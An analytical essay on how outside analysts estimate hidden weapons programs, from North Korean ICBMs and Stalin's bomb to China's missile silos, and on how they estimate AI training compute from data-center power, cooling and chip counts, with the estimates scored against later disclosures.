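In 1995 American intelligence agencies predicted that no new country would acquire a missile able to reach the contiguous United States in the next 15 years. Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, to review the threat. Its members had access to secret information, so their report was not an open-source estimate. In July 1998 they warned that countries such as North Korea and Iran could build such missiles within about five years of deciding to do so.

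The following month, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, which made the warning seem prescient. But the rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, and North Korea did not test an ICBM until 2017. If its leaders had decided to build one by 1998, the five-year figure was too short by at least 14 years. The commission's defenders can reply that nobody outside knew when North Korea had made that decision, and that the commission had described what was possible. The 1995 forecast, which the commission's supporters had attacked as complacent, was correct for the full 15 years.

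In a 2012 report for the RAND Corporation, the German rocket engineer Markus Schiller argued that the North Korean missile threat was largely a bluff, nearly the opposite of Rumsfeld's view. North Korea appeared to have several working missile types after very few test flights, which no other country had managed. Schiller thought the most likely explanation was that it had acquired old Soviet missiles and parts and could not make many more. Each launch would therefore use up part of a limited stock, and he thought the main purpose of the launches was political.

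That April, North Korea had paraded six apparent ICBMs of a type called the KN-08. Schiller and a colleague, Robert Schmucker, examined the photographs and concluded that all six were mock-ups, because the missiles differed from one another and their parts did not fit together properly. Other analysts, including Jeffrey Lewis, agreed that the displayed missiles were fake but thought they represented a real design in development. North Korea never flew the KN-08 and flew a different missile instead, which favors Schiller's view of the KN-08.

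In 2017 North Korea tested ICBMs three times, firing them almost straight up so that they would land in the sea near Japan. David Wright, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimated how far each would have flown on a normal path.

| Date | Missile | Peak altitude | Distance flown | Estimated maximum range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 4 | Hwasong-14 | 2,800 km | 930 km | 6,700 km |
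| July 28 | Hwasong-14 | 3,700 km | 1,000 km | 10,400 km |
| November 29 | Hwasong-15 | 4,475 km | 950 km | over 13,000 km |

A simple calculation shows how an outsider gets from altitude to range. If a missile coasts upward to a height *h*, its speed when the engine stops is roughly:

speed² = 2 × g × R × h ÷ (R + h)

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers, and g is the acceleration of gravity. For the November test, this gives a speed of 7.2 kilometers per second. Fired at the best angle for range, a missile with that speed would travel about 9,900 kilometers. But a missile that climbs steeply loses more speed to gravity while its engine burns, so the same missile would go faster on a normal path. A 5 percent increase in speed raises the range to about 12,600 kilometers, close to Wright's figure.

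A heavier warhead lowers the missile's speed, which sharply reduces its range. Wright thought the missile had probably carried a very light dummy warhead and could not have carried a nuclear one the full 13,000 kilometers. The tests also left doubt about whether a warhead would survive the heat of reentry on a normal path.

Even so, the tests refuted the broader claim that North Korea had no realistic way to expand its missile force. It launched more than 60 ballistic missiles in 2022 and began flight-testing solid-fuel ICBMs in 2023. Schiller was closer than the Rumsfeld Commission to the true state of the program at the time he wrote, but his explanation for its slowness led him to underestimate its later progress.

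### Where did the engines come from?

North Korea tested its Musudan missile about eight times in 2016, and only one flight clearly succeeded. In 2017, a new engine in a different missile worked almost immediately, which started an argument about the country's engines.

That August, Michael Elleman of the IISS argued that the new engine was a modified RD-250, a Soviet design. He compared photographs of the two engines and calculated the new one's thrust. A factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, had made the RD-250, and Elleman thought criminal networks had probably smuggled engines out of Russia or Ukraine. In 2011, Ukraine had caught two North Koreans trying to photograph secret missile documents.

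The Ukrainian government and the factory denied supplying any engines, saying that production had ended years earlier and that the engines had gone to Russia for space rockets. American intelligence officials told Reuters that North Korea could probably make the engines itself. Some outside analysts, including Lewis, accepted that the design had Soviet origins but doubted that North Korea had imported finished engines. The RD-250 has two combustion chambers and the North Korean engine has one, so somebody had to redesign it substantially. Elleman thought foreign specialists might have done it.

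Photographs can show that an engine resembles a known family much better than they can show who built it. Nobody has made public a shipping record or a recovered engine that would settle the question. In a 2019 article, Schiller again argued that North Korea's progress was too fast to explain without extensive foreign help. The later launches show that North Korea could obtain enough engines for a sustained program, but they don't rule out foreign help with the design or the parts.

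### Missile bases and empty silos

In November 2018, five months after President Trump met Kim Jong Un, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a report on North Korea's undeclared missile bases. Its researchers had located 13 of an estimated 20 and described one, Sakkanmol, in detail. The *New York Times* covered the report under a headline about a "great deception" and suggested that North Korea was offering to dismantle one launch site while secretly improving others.

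The South Korean government objected that it and the United States had known about Sakkanmol for years, and that North Korea had never promised to close the base. Critics added that the satellite image was from March, before the summit, and that the base was for short-range missiles. Kim had publicly ordered the mass production of missiles that January.

CSIS was right that the bases existed, and nobody seriously disputed their locations. It was also right to call them "undeclared", because North Korea had not given anyone a list. The claim of deception was the false alarm, and it depended on what Kim had agreed to, not on anything in the pictures.

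Outsiders had a clearer success in 2021, when they found three missile silo fields in China. According to Korda, the fields have roughly 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia operates and about 130 fewer than the United States has. Some Chinese commentators said one of the sites was a wind farm, but U.S. Strategic Command quickly confirmed the finds and said it had been warning about China's buildup all along.

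The outsiders also found the silo fields quickly. They found the first a little over a year after work began there and the second after about four months, compared with a median lag of three and a half years for the secret nuclear sites. A silo field is harder to hide than a centrifuge hall because it covers hundreds of square kilometers in a regular grid.

Satellite images can't show whether a closed silo contains a missile. Lewis suggested in 2021 that China might be planning a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to target them all. The United States once planned something similar, with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. Counting every shelter as a missile would have given 23 times the true number.

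Even silos that contain missiles may not be ready to fire. In an October 1963 estimate, which the State Department later published, American analysts counted about 220 Soviet ICBM launchers but judged only 105 to 120 operational. According to Kataev's papers, in the early 1980s the Soviet Union kept about 100 missiles, roughly 7 percent of its ICBM force, in silos without warheads.

The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, enough to fill about a third of the silos. The same outside count of silos is consistent with a little over 100 warheads now, if each of those missiles carries one, and with 960 if China eventually fills every silo with a missile carrying three.

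## Why do outside estimates go wrong?

Bollfrass's four patterns, which he summarized for Good Authority, show which programs analysts tend to misjudge but don't explain how the mistakes happen. Most of the known errors come from eight causes, and several can affect the same estimate. An analyst can usually predict the direction in which each cause will bias an estimate, and can test for it before publishing. Governments make the same mistakes, and some of the best-documented cases are theirs because they have since opened their files.

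### Assuming a rival will copy your method

Analysts who know how one country built a weapon tend to use that country's experience as a timetable for everyone else, which is called mirror-imaging. They usually predict too late a date, because a rival may skip steps, steal technical information or accept drawbacks that the first country avoided. Mirror-imaging can also lead analysts to miss a whole program, as it did with Iraq's calutrons.

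The best-known example comes from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves gave three forecasts of a Soviet bomb within three months in 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it cared about secrecy. In November he told the Senate that a completely secret Soviet program would probably take 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". The Soviets tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, less than four years later, so his 20-year estimate was more than five times too long.

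Groves had asked people who seemed well placed to know. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes his talks with the companies that had built the American plants. An official at DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, told him that workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". In June 1945, three executives gave a government committee their estimates of how long the Soviets would need:

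| Company | Type of plant | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Plutonium, like Hanford | At least 4–5 years, given the basic plans |
| Westinghouse | Electromagnetic uranium separation | At least 3 years to full operation, with German help |
| Union Carbide | Uranium separation by gas diffusion | At least 10 years without American knowledge |

The United States built all three types of plant at once because it did not know which would work best, but a rival needed only one. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the ten-year estimate for gas diffusion had no bearing on its date. DuPont's estimate was much closer, although it covered only the plant and assumed that the Soviets had plans for it. Soviet spies had in fact obtained many details of the American program.

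In June 1948 Groves still wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would need at least a decade, even if the United States had sent them every blueprint in 1945. He pointed out that one plant had required 12,000 construction drawings. But a second country may have needed to do far less work than the Americans had done.

Groves was also confident because he knew, as few others did, that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. But hardly anyone had prospected for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful. Gordin argues that the shortages Groves expected did slow the Soviets down, but Groves did not account for Stalin's power to put the bomb ahead of civilian needs and take factories from occupied Europe. Groves also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters.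 Some physicists with less secret information made a closer guess of five or six years, but Gordin does not think they understood the industrial problems better.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that CIA analysts used the American timetable even more literally. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a small test reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942, 31 months before its first bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

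There was evidence that the Soviets had more uranium than the analysts assumed. A source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany had reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no known use except in making uranium metal, and the Soviets were receiving enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts discounted this because it was more than they thought Soviet mines could support, but they had based their estimate of what the mines could supply on prewar geological surveys.

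Analysts can test for mirror-imaging by estimating the same quantity from two kinds of evidence that share no assumptions. If the results differ widely, at least one assumption is wrong, and it may be the one the analyst prefers. Analysts can also list the steps on the rival's fastest route and cross out any that the rival could buy, steal or skip.

Mirror-imaging was probably not the only reason for the American error. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, Timothy McDonnell emphasizes that American intelligence had almost no access to the Soviet program. Nancy Gallagher suggests that officials like Groves may have kept up the belief that Soviet science was slow because it supported a tougher policy toward Moscow. The lack of access also helps explain the mirror-imaging, since analysts had little besides American experience to fill the gap. According to the National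 Security Archive, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb three weeks after the Soviets had tested one, just before President Truman announced the test.

### Old trends and spare capacity

An analyst who carries an old trend forward will be wrong when a government changes its plans. The estimate will be too low if a slow program speeds up, as China's did after 2019, and too high if a fast one stops. In the late 1960s, for example, some American estimates put the number of Soviet launchers for shooting down missiles as high as 7,000. The two countries then agreed to limit such defenses, and Yusuf notes that only the system around Moscow remained, with about 100 launchers.

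Forecast dates can also keep moving later. Gordin found that people who said in 1945 that the Soviets would have a bomb in "five years" were still saying "five years" in 1947 and 1949. An analyst can catch this by converting each forecast to a calendar date and comparing it with the previous forecast's date. If the date moves a year later every year, the forecast probably isn't based on new evidence. For quantities, the best test is to score only the change since the last known figure, as Wohlstetter did with Soviet missiles.

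Another common mistake is to assume that a country that can build a weapon intends to. Schneider found that American agencies did this with Taiwan. This usually produces false alarms, because many countries that could build a weapon never do. But it can also cause misses. Yusuf thinks early forecasters put too much weight on technology, which led them to worry mainly about industrialized countries until China tested a bomb in 1964.

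Analysts can check whether they are reading too much into a country's capacity to build a weapon by counting the countries that have had the same capacity and not used it. Suppose 30 countries could build a bomb within ten years, and experience suggests that three will. Capacity alone then justifies a forecast of 10 percent for each country. A higher forecast needs evidence about the particular government, such as a purchase that would make little sense without a weapons program.

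### When several sources are really one

Circular reporting makes readers too confident in an estimate, whether it is too high or too low. It probably exaggerates threats more often than it understates them, because people are more likely to repeat alarming claims. Karber's figure of 2,350 Chinese warheads is an example.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a secret plant exists, and that a source is four times as likely to report the plant if it exists as if it doesn't. One report raises the chance to about 31 percent, and three independent reports raise it to about 88 percent. But if two of the three sources copied the third, the chance is still about 31 percent.

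Analysts can check whether reports are independent by tracing each one back to someone who saw, measured or counted something, and then counting those people instead of the reports. Shared mistakes and suspiciously exact matches suggest copying. Often the earliest source they can find is an unnamed official, and then it is safest to treat every report that could have come from that official as one source.

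A claim can also change as people pass it on. Lord Butler, who led a British review of intelligence on Iraq, said that long reporting chains may have been one reason so much of it was unreliable (Acronym's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'*, 2004). If each person repeats a message correctly nine times out of ten, it has a 59 percent chance of still being correct after five retellings.

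Forecasters can share an assumption that tracing their sources will not expose. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts and policymakers have long held a common view of how nuclear weapons spread, which shapes how they interpret the past and the future. Forecasters can also agree on a number but mean different things by it. Gordin points out that "five years" to a Soviet bomb could have meant five years to a working reactor, a first test or a sizable stockpile. It helps to ask each forecaster exactly what event they are predicting and why.

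Leakers with a stake in the outcome cause a related problem, because they choose which facts outsiders receive. They exaggerate when they want action and understate when they want to protect a negotiation or a reputation. For instance, the opposition group behind the false claim about Tehran in 2015 wanted to stop a nuclear agreement.

An analyst can test a leak by working out what else would have to be true if it were true, then checking that without the leaker's help. Defense One describes how Jeffrey Lewis's team did this with the Tehran claim. Known Iranian enrichment sites had ventilation systems and electrical substations, but satellite images of the office showed neither. A 3-D model indicated that the building was too small for the equipment. The team also used social media and a location app to find someone who had been there, and that person said the company regularly brought in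 foreign contractors.

A source with a good record can still be unreliable on a new subject. Butler said some of the mistaken reports on Iraq may have come from normally reliable agents reporting on matters outside their usual territory.

### Concealment and bluff

Concealment causes outsiders to miss real weapons, while decoys and boasts cause false alarms. A government may use both. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that his country already knew the secret of the atomic bomb. When the Soviets tested one in 1949, they kept quiet about it. Gordin explains that they feared an American attack both times. They thought that pretending to have a bomb might deter an attack, but that news of a real one might provoke an attack before they had built a stockpile.

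Analysts can ask which parts of the evidence would be expensive to fake. A dummy missile costs little, but a dummy factory that uses as much power and employs as many people as a real one costs a great deal. For hidden sites, such as Syria's disguised reactor, analysts have to estimate how likely the search was to find anything. If satellite images would reveal a certain kind of plant only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the odds that one exists by just a fifth.

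When outsiders publish what gave a site away, they can help countries hide their facilities better in the future. Defense One cites evidence that China began new efforts to hide military facilities because of the detail visible on Google Earth.

### Overcorrection and the rush to publish

After a failure, analysts often err in the opposite direction. Butler found that British judgments on Iraq before the 2003 war were "too influenced by past underestimates". According to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report, he also found signs of worst-case estimates that the government's Joint Intelligence Committee had not always labeled as such. He thought the committee's nuclear assessments in the 1990s were better than its chemical and biological ones. In the nuclear assessments, the committee stated where and why earlier ones had been wrong, and it considered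 other explanations.

The CIA's *Watching the Bear* explains why Cold War analysts leaned toward the worst case. They thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defense. That difference can justify acting on a small risk, but it doesn't justify calling the risk large. Suppose missing a real program would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm. A government should then act if the chance of a program is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent, but the analyst should still report the chance as estimated.

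False alarms can also do harm. Joshua Rovner, who contributed to the same roundtable as Jackson and colleagues, says they can encourage war and gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. Analysts can guard against overcorrection by publishing their best estimate and their worst case separately, and by saying what new evidence, apart from the earlier failure, has changed their minds.

Publication incentives also favor false alarms, because a secret weapons plant attracts more attention than a warehouse. Amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for a nuclear test site and the round foundation of a hotel for the start of a secret nuclear facility. Defense One reports that such errors received publicity before anyone corrected them. In *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts*, an account of a course it held in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists warns against the temptation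 to sacrifice accuracy to be first. It also says that newcomers can take years to become highly competent and that the field has few ways to pass on its skills.

Even careful analysts will produce some false alarms if they publish only alarming findings. Suppose 100 analysts each examine a different ordinary building, and each has a 3 percent chance of mistaking it for a weapons plant. On average, three will publish an alarming report and 97 will publish nothing. Readers can ask how many other sites an analyst examined and rejected, and whether the analyst would have published a dull result.

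### How sure should an analyst be?

All these errors do more damage when analysts are overconfident. The largest public test of overconfidence among security professionals is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, in which Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials at four military education programs between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined, but some were forecasts.

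Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" to everything.

The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever possibility Friedman asked about. He asked some whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 pairs of opposite questions like this, the average probabilities added up to 110 percent, when they should have been no more than 100. An analyst who asks only whether a building is a centrifuge plant may therefore start with a bias toward yes. A simple safeguard is to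 estimate the chances of a warehouse, a workshop and a centrifuge plant together, and make them add up to 100 percent.

Friedman gave some officials, chosen at random, a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which they spent an average of two minutes reading. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not seen it, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. The trained group still did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering "50 percent". Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not measure whether the benefit lasted.

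These were quick answers to survey questions, and the participants were not outside analysts. Careful research and review may produce better judgments. An earlier study that Friedman cites found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. But members of the public who took one of Friedman's surveys were about as overconfident as the officials, so there is little reason to expect outsiders to avoid overconfidence.

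### Do outsiders correct one another in time?

In *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, a 2023 presentation to Department of Energy advisers, the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart compares outsiders with American intelligence agencies. She says outsiders are faster, have more varied backgrounds, and can share their findings across agencies and borders because nothing is classified. But they review one another's work only informally and voluntarily, while the agencies' review is formal and mandatory. As a result, she warns, outsiders' mistakes can spread quickly and use up officials' time.

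Politico's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft* reports that Karber's estimate of China's arsenal circulated among top Pentagon officials and led to a congressional hearing. His students' sources included a fictional Chinese television drama, which a formal reviewer would probably have questioned.

The reply to Zegart is that outsiders publish their evidence, so rivals can check it. Agencies have mandatory review, but the reviewers may share the same secret sources and assumptions. A 2004 Senate report blamed "group think" for American errors on Iraq (PBS, 2004). Outside critics were freer to disagree.

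Such corrections have sometimes been very fast. In July 2020, Iran described a fire as an incident at an "industrial shed" under construction. Within six days, the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images that contradicted this account, as Zegart's presentation shows. Lewis's team refuted the Tehran claim about as quickly, while the nuclear negotiations were still under way. Each claim was about a specific building that outsiders could examine from a distance.

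Critics also answered Karber, but only after officials had spent time on his figure. On Iraq's aluminum tubes, outsiders published sound objections about six months before the invasion, early enough to matter, but the American and British governments did not change course. At Sverdlovsk, rivals could not correct the false Soviet account for years because the evidence was hidden inside the Soviet Union.

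Voluntary review also depends on someone caring enough to check. Critics respond to a dramatic claim within days, but they may overlook a familiar number in a table. For example, Norris and Kristensen left their old figure for China unchanged for over a decade before halving it themselves.

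## How accurately can outsiders measure the computing power behind AI?

AI developers seldom disclose a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, so outsiders estimate it from buildings, electricity and chips. The method resembles estimating plutonium from a reactor's heat. In both cases, analysts measure something visible, then multiply it by several quantities they can't observe.

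### From a building to its chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, keeps a detailed public list of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. In one case they had read only that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

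From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse. Analysts tell them apart by looking for cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units also indicate the site's size, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products:

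IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Permits are a useful check. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these list the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest sites it increasingly covers only part of it. Suppliers' accounts help too. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked a Memphis data center through the company that rented it gas turbines. That company had 1,140 megawatts of turbines on order for this one customer.

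To estimate the number of chips from electrical power, an analyst needs to know the type of chip. Companies sometimes announce it. Otherwise, Epoch infers it from estimates of who bought which chips, assuming the chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

### Colossus 2, worked through

That Memphis data center, Colossus 2, belongs to SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its IT power at 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 led the ranking in September, but in October Epoch raised its figure for New Carlisle, an Indiana site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, from 910 to 1,037 megawatts.

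Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Nvidia B200 and B300 chips at the site. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the researchers put server power at 1,944 watts for each of the newer chips and 1,833 watts for each of the older ones. They add 14 percent for networking and other equipment. If all the chips are the newer type:

946,000,000 ÷ (1,944 × 1.14) ≈ 427,000 chips

If the site had only the older type, it would hold 453,000 chips. Either type can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, an earlier Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. The site therefore has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, compared with Epoch's own figure of 1.112 million.

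An H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch thinks most leading developers use for training. Suppose SpaceX devotes half the site to one model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), and the chips do useful work at 30 percent of their top speed. That is the rate Huawei reported for a large training run on its own chips, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) note in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Then:

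1,112,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 7,776,000 × 0.3 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 2.0 |
| Share of the site used for the run | 25% | 50% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 90 days | 135 days | 2.25 |
| Efficiency | 20% | 30% | 45% | 2.25 |

The range for power comes from Epoch, which estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The other ranges are rough assumptions. If the errors are independent, the combined range is about 1.0 to 6.7 × 10²⁷ operations, so the top is nearly seven times the bottom. Knowing the site's power exactly would only reduce that ratio to six. The largest unknown is how much of the site SpaceX would use for the run, which satellite images can't show. Epoch lists SpaceX's AI division, Anthropic and the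 coding company Cursor as the users of Colossus 2.

Estimates are also less certain if nobody has announced which type of chip a site uses. A site with 946 megawatts of H100s would have about 40 percent less computing power than Epoch estimates for Colossus 2.

Anyone can test the same formula on a model whose training compute is public. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3 405B, which it trained on 16,000 H100s. With the same assumptions of 90 days and 30 percent efficiency, the formula gives 7.4 × 10²⁵, almost twice the reported figure. This is mainly because the formula assumes 8-bit numbers, while Meta used 16-bit ones, which an H100 processes at half the speed. Correcting for this gives 3.7 × 10²⁵, although a match that close is partly luck.

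### Checking the power estimates

Outsiders can check electrical power better than any other part of the chain. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 megawatts.

Epoch's cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value at sites where Epoch had one, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. But Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data, and the largest error was bigger before that adjustment. Errors at new sites may therefore be larger, which is a reason to prefer the wider factor of 1.4.

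Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch once mistook air-cooled equipment for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, which put each building's total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

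The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two case studies by an imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch's list. On April 21, 2025, the developer of a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The developer first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

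The other case was Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis data centers. The local utility had labeled one substation on a satellite image as 150 megawatts. The analyst inferred that a second substation of about the same size could also supply 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's announcement. The labeled substation supplied 142 megawatts. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after the public complained.

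The Federation concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than for measuring activity inside a finished building. In both cases, the images were useful largely because the analyst could compare them with a specific statement by a company or utility.

### The estimates scored

SpaceX and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Outsiders can check their estimates against the companies' prospectuses, where false statements carry legal penalties. The table compares outside estimates with these and other disclosures.

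| Quantity | Outside figure | Disclosure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity, Google building in Omaha | 210.5 MW | 212 MW | −1% |
| Colossus 1, power | 340 MW | more than 300 MW | at most +13% |
| Colossus 1, chips | up to 230,000 | over 220,000 | at most +5% |
| OpenAI's computing power, end of 2024 | 506,000 H100s | 384,000 H100s | +32% |
| OpenAI's computing power, end of 2025 | 1.64 million H100s | 1.74 million H100s | −6% |
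| Llama 3 405B, training compute | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | +94% |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $23.5 billion | $16.3 billion | +44% |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | over $180 billion | up to $567 billion | −68% |

These pairs are not a random sample, and some of the outside figures were calculated after the answer was known. The Llama error comes from using the formula above without correction.

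The figures for Colossus 1 come from Epoch AI, which compared its estimates with the announcement that Anthropic would rent the site. Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing power, in H100s, from the company's reported cloud spending. It checked the result against a calculation from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, which was 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. The spending-based estimate was less reliable for 2024, but the error bars of the two methods overlap.

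The revenue error shows how easily an outsider can misread a fast-growing company. In May 2026 Anthropic said its annual revenue rate was $47 billion. Half of that is $23.5 billion, but its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The annual rate was based on spring sales, which were much higher than January's.

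Outsiders' estimates were least accurate for Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (September 2026) counted more than $180 billion in commitments from the company's own announcements. The following month, Forlini reported that the company's filing showed plans to spend up to $567 billion (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

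Most of the gap came from deals whose prices were secret. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an earlier count, includes at least $100 billion for Amazon but no amount for Google and the chip designer Broadcom, only a capacity of about 3.5 gigawatts. In *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*, Parekh (2026) reports figures from a draft of the filing of $110 billion for Amazon, $111 billion for Google's cloud service and at least $160 billion for Broadcom. The outside figure for Amazon was therefore close, but the missing Google and Broadcom amounts came to more than $270 billion. Epoch's rule of thumb that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power would have put 3.5 gigawatts at roughly $133 billion, which is too low but much closer than leaving the amount out.

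Even the disclosed total depends on what is counted. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, highlights commitments of $441 billion, while Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, describes $800 billion in chip contracts. The September count was 59 percent below the first figure and 78 percent below the second. The figures may differ partly because people treat deals that could fall through differently. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report that $213.8 billion of the commitments are conditional or can be terminated.

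### Was Colossus 2 the first gigawatt site?

A company's filing largely resolved a public dispute over the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. In January 2026, Musk announced that it was the first gigawatt-scale computing cluster for training AI and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April (Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*). Epoch replied that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run its reported 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May (3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, 2026).

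That spring, SpaceX said in its prospectus that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together provided about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. Colossus 1 accounts for at least 300 megawatts of this, which leaves at most about 700 for Colossus 2. If SpaceX and Musk measured power in the same way, Musk's claim of a gigawatt for Colossus 2 was still more than 40 percent too high several months after he made it. Epoch was right that he had announced the gigawatt too early, but nobody can check its estimate of 350 megawatts because SpaceX has not disclosed Colossus 2's capacity in January.

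In June, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had at least 830 megawatts of server power. This is still Epoch's current figure, and it is only partly independent of the company because it relies in part on an expansion described in SpaceX's filing. Multiplying it by the usual 1.14 to get total facility power gives 946 megawatts. Epoch's checks from outside the building gave slightly lower totals, about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment and 900 based on the gas turbines.

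### DeepSeek, Huawei and other open disputes

Disclosures have not settled several other arguments.

| Open question | Low figure | High figure | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025, as a share of OpenAI's | 42% | 74% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips, in Nvidia chips for training | 1,600 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 | 200,000 | about 800,000 | 4 |
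| AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 10,000 | several hundred thousand | over 20 |

The high figure for Anthropic comes from its rival OpenAI, which put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4 in an April 2026 memo to investors (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was arguing that it had the advantage, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. But its figures still put Anthropic at about 74 percent of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year, which suggests the gap was larger. Both comparisons could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

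The argument over the Chinese developer DeepSeek began with its V3 model. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the model's final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours in total. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that came to about $5.6 million. The following month, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation and had servers worth about $1.6 billion.

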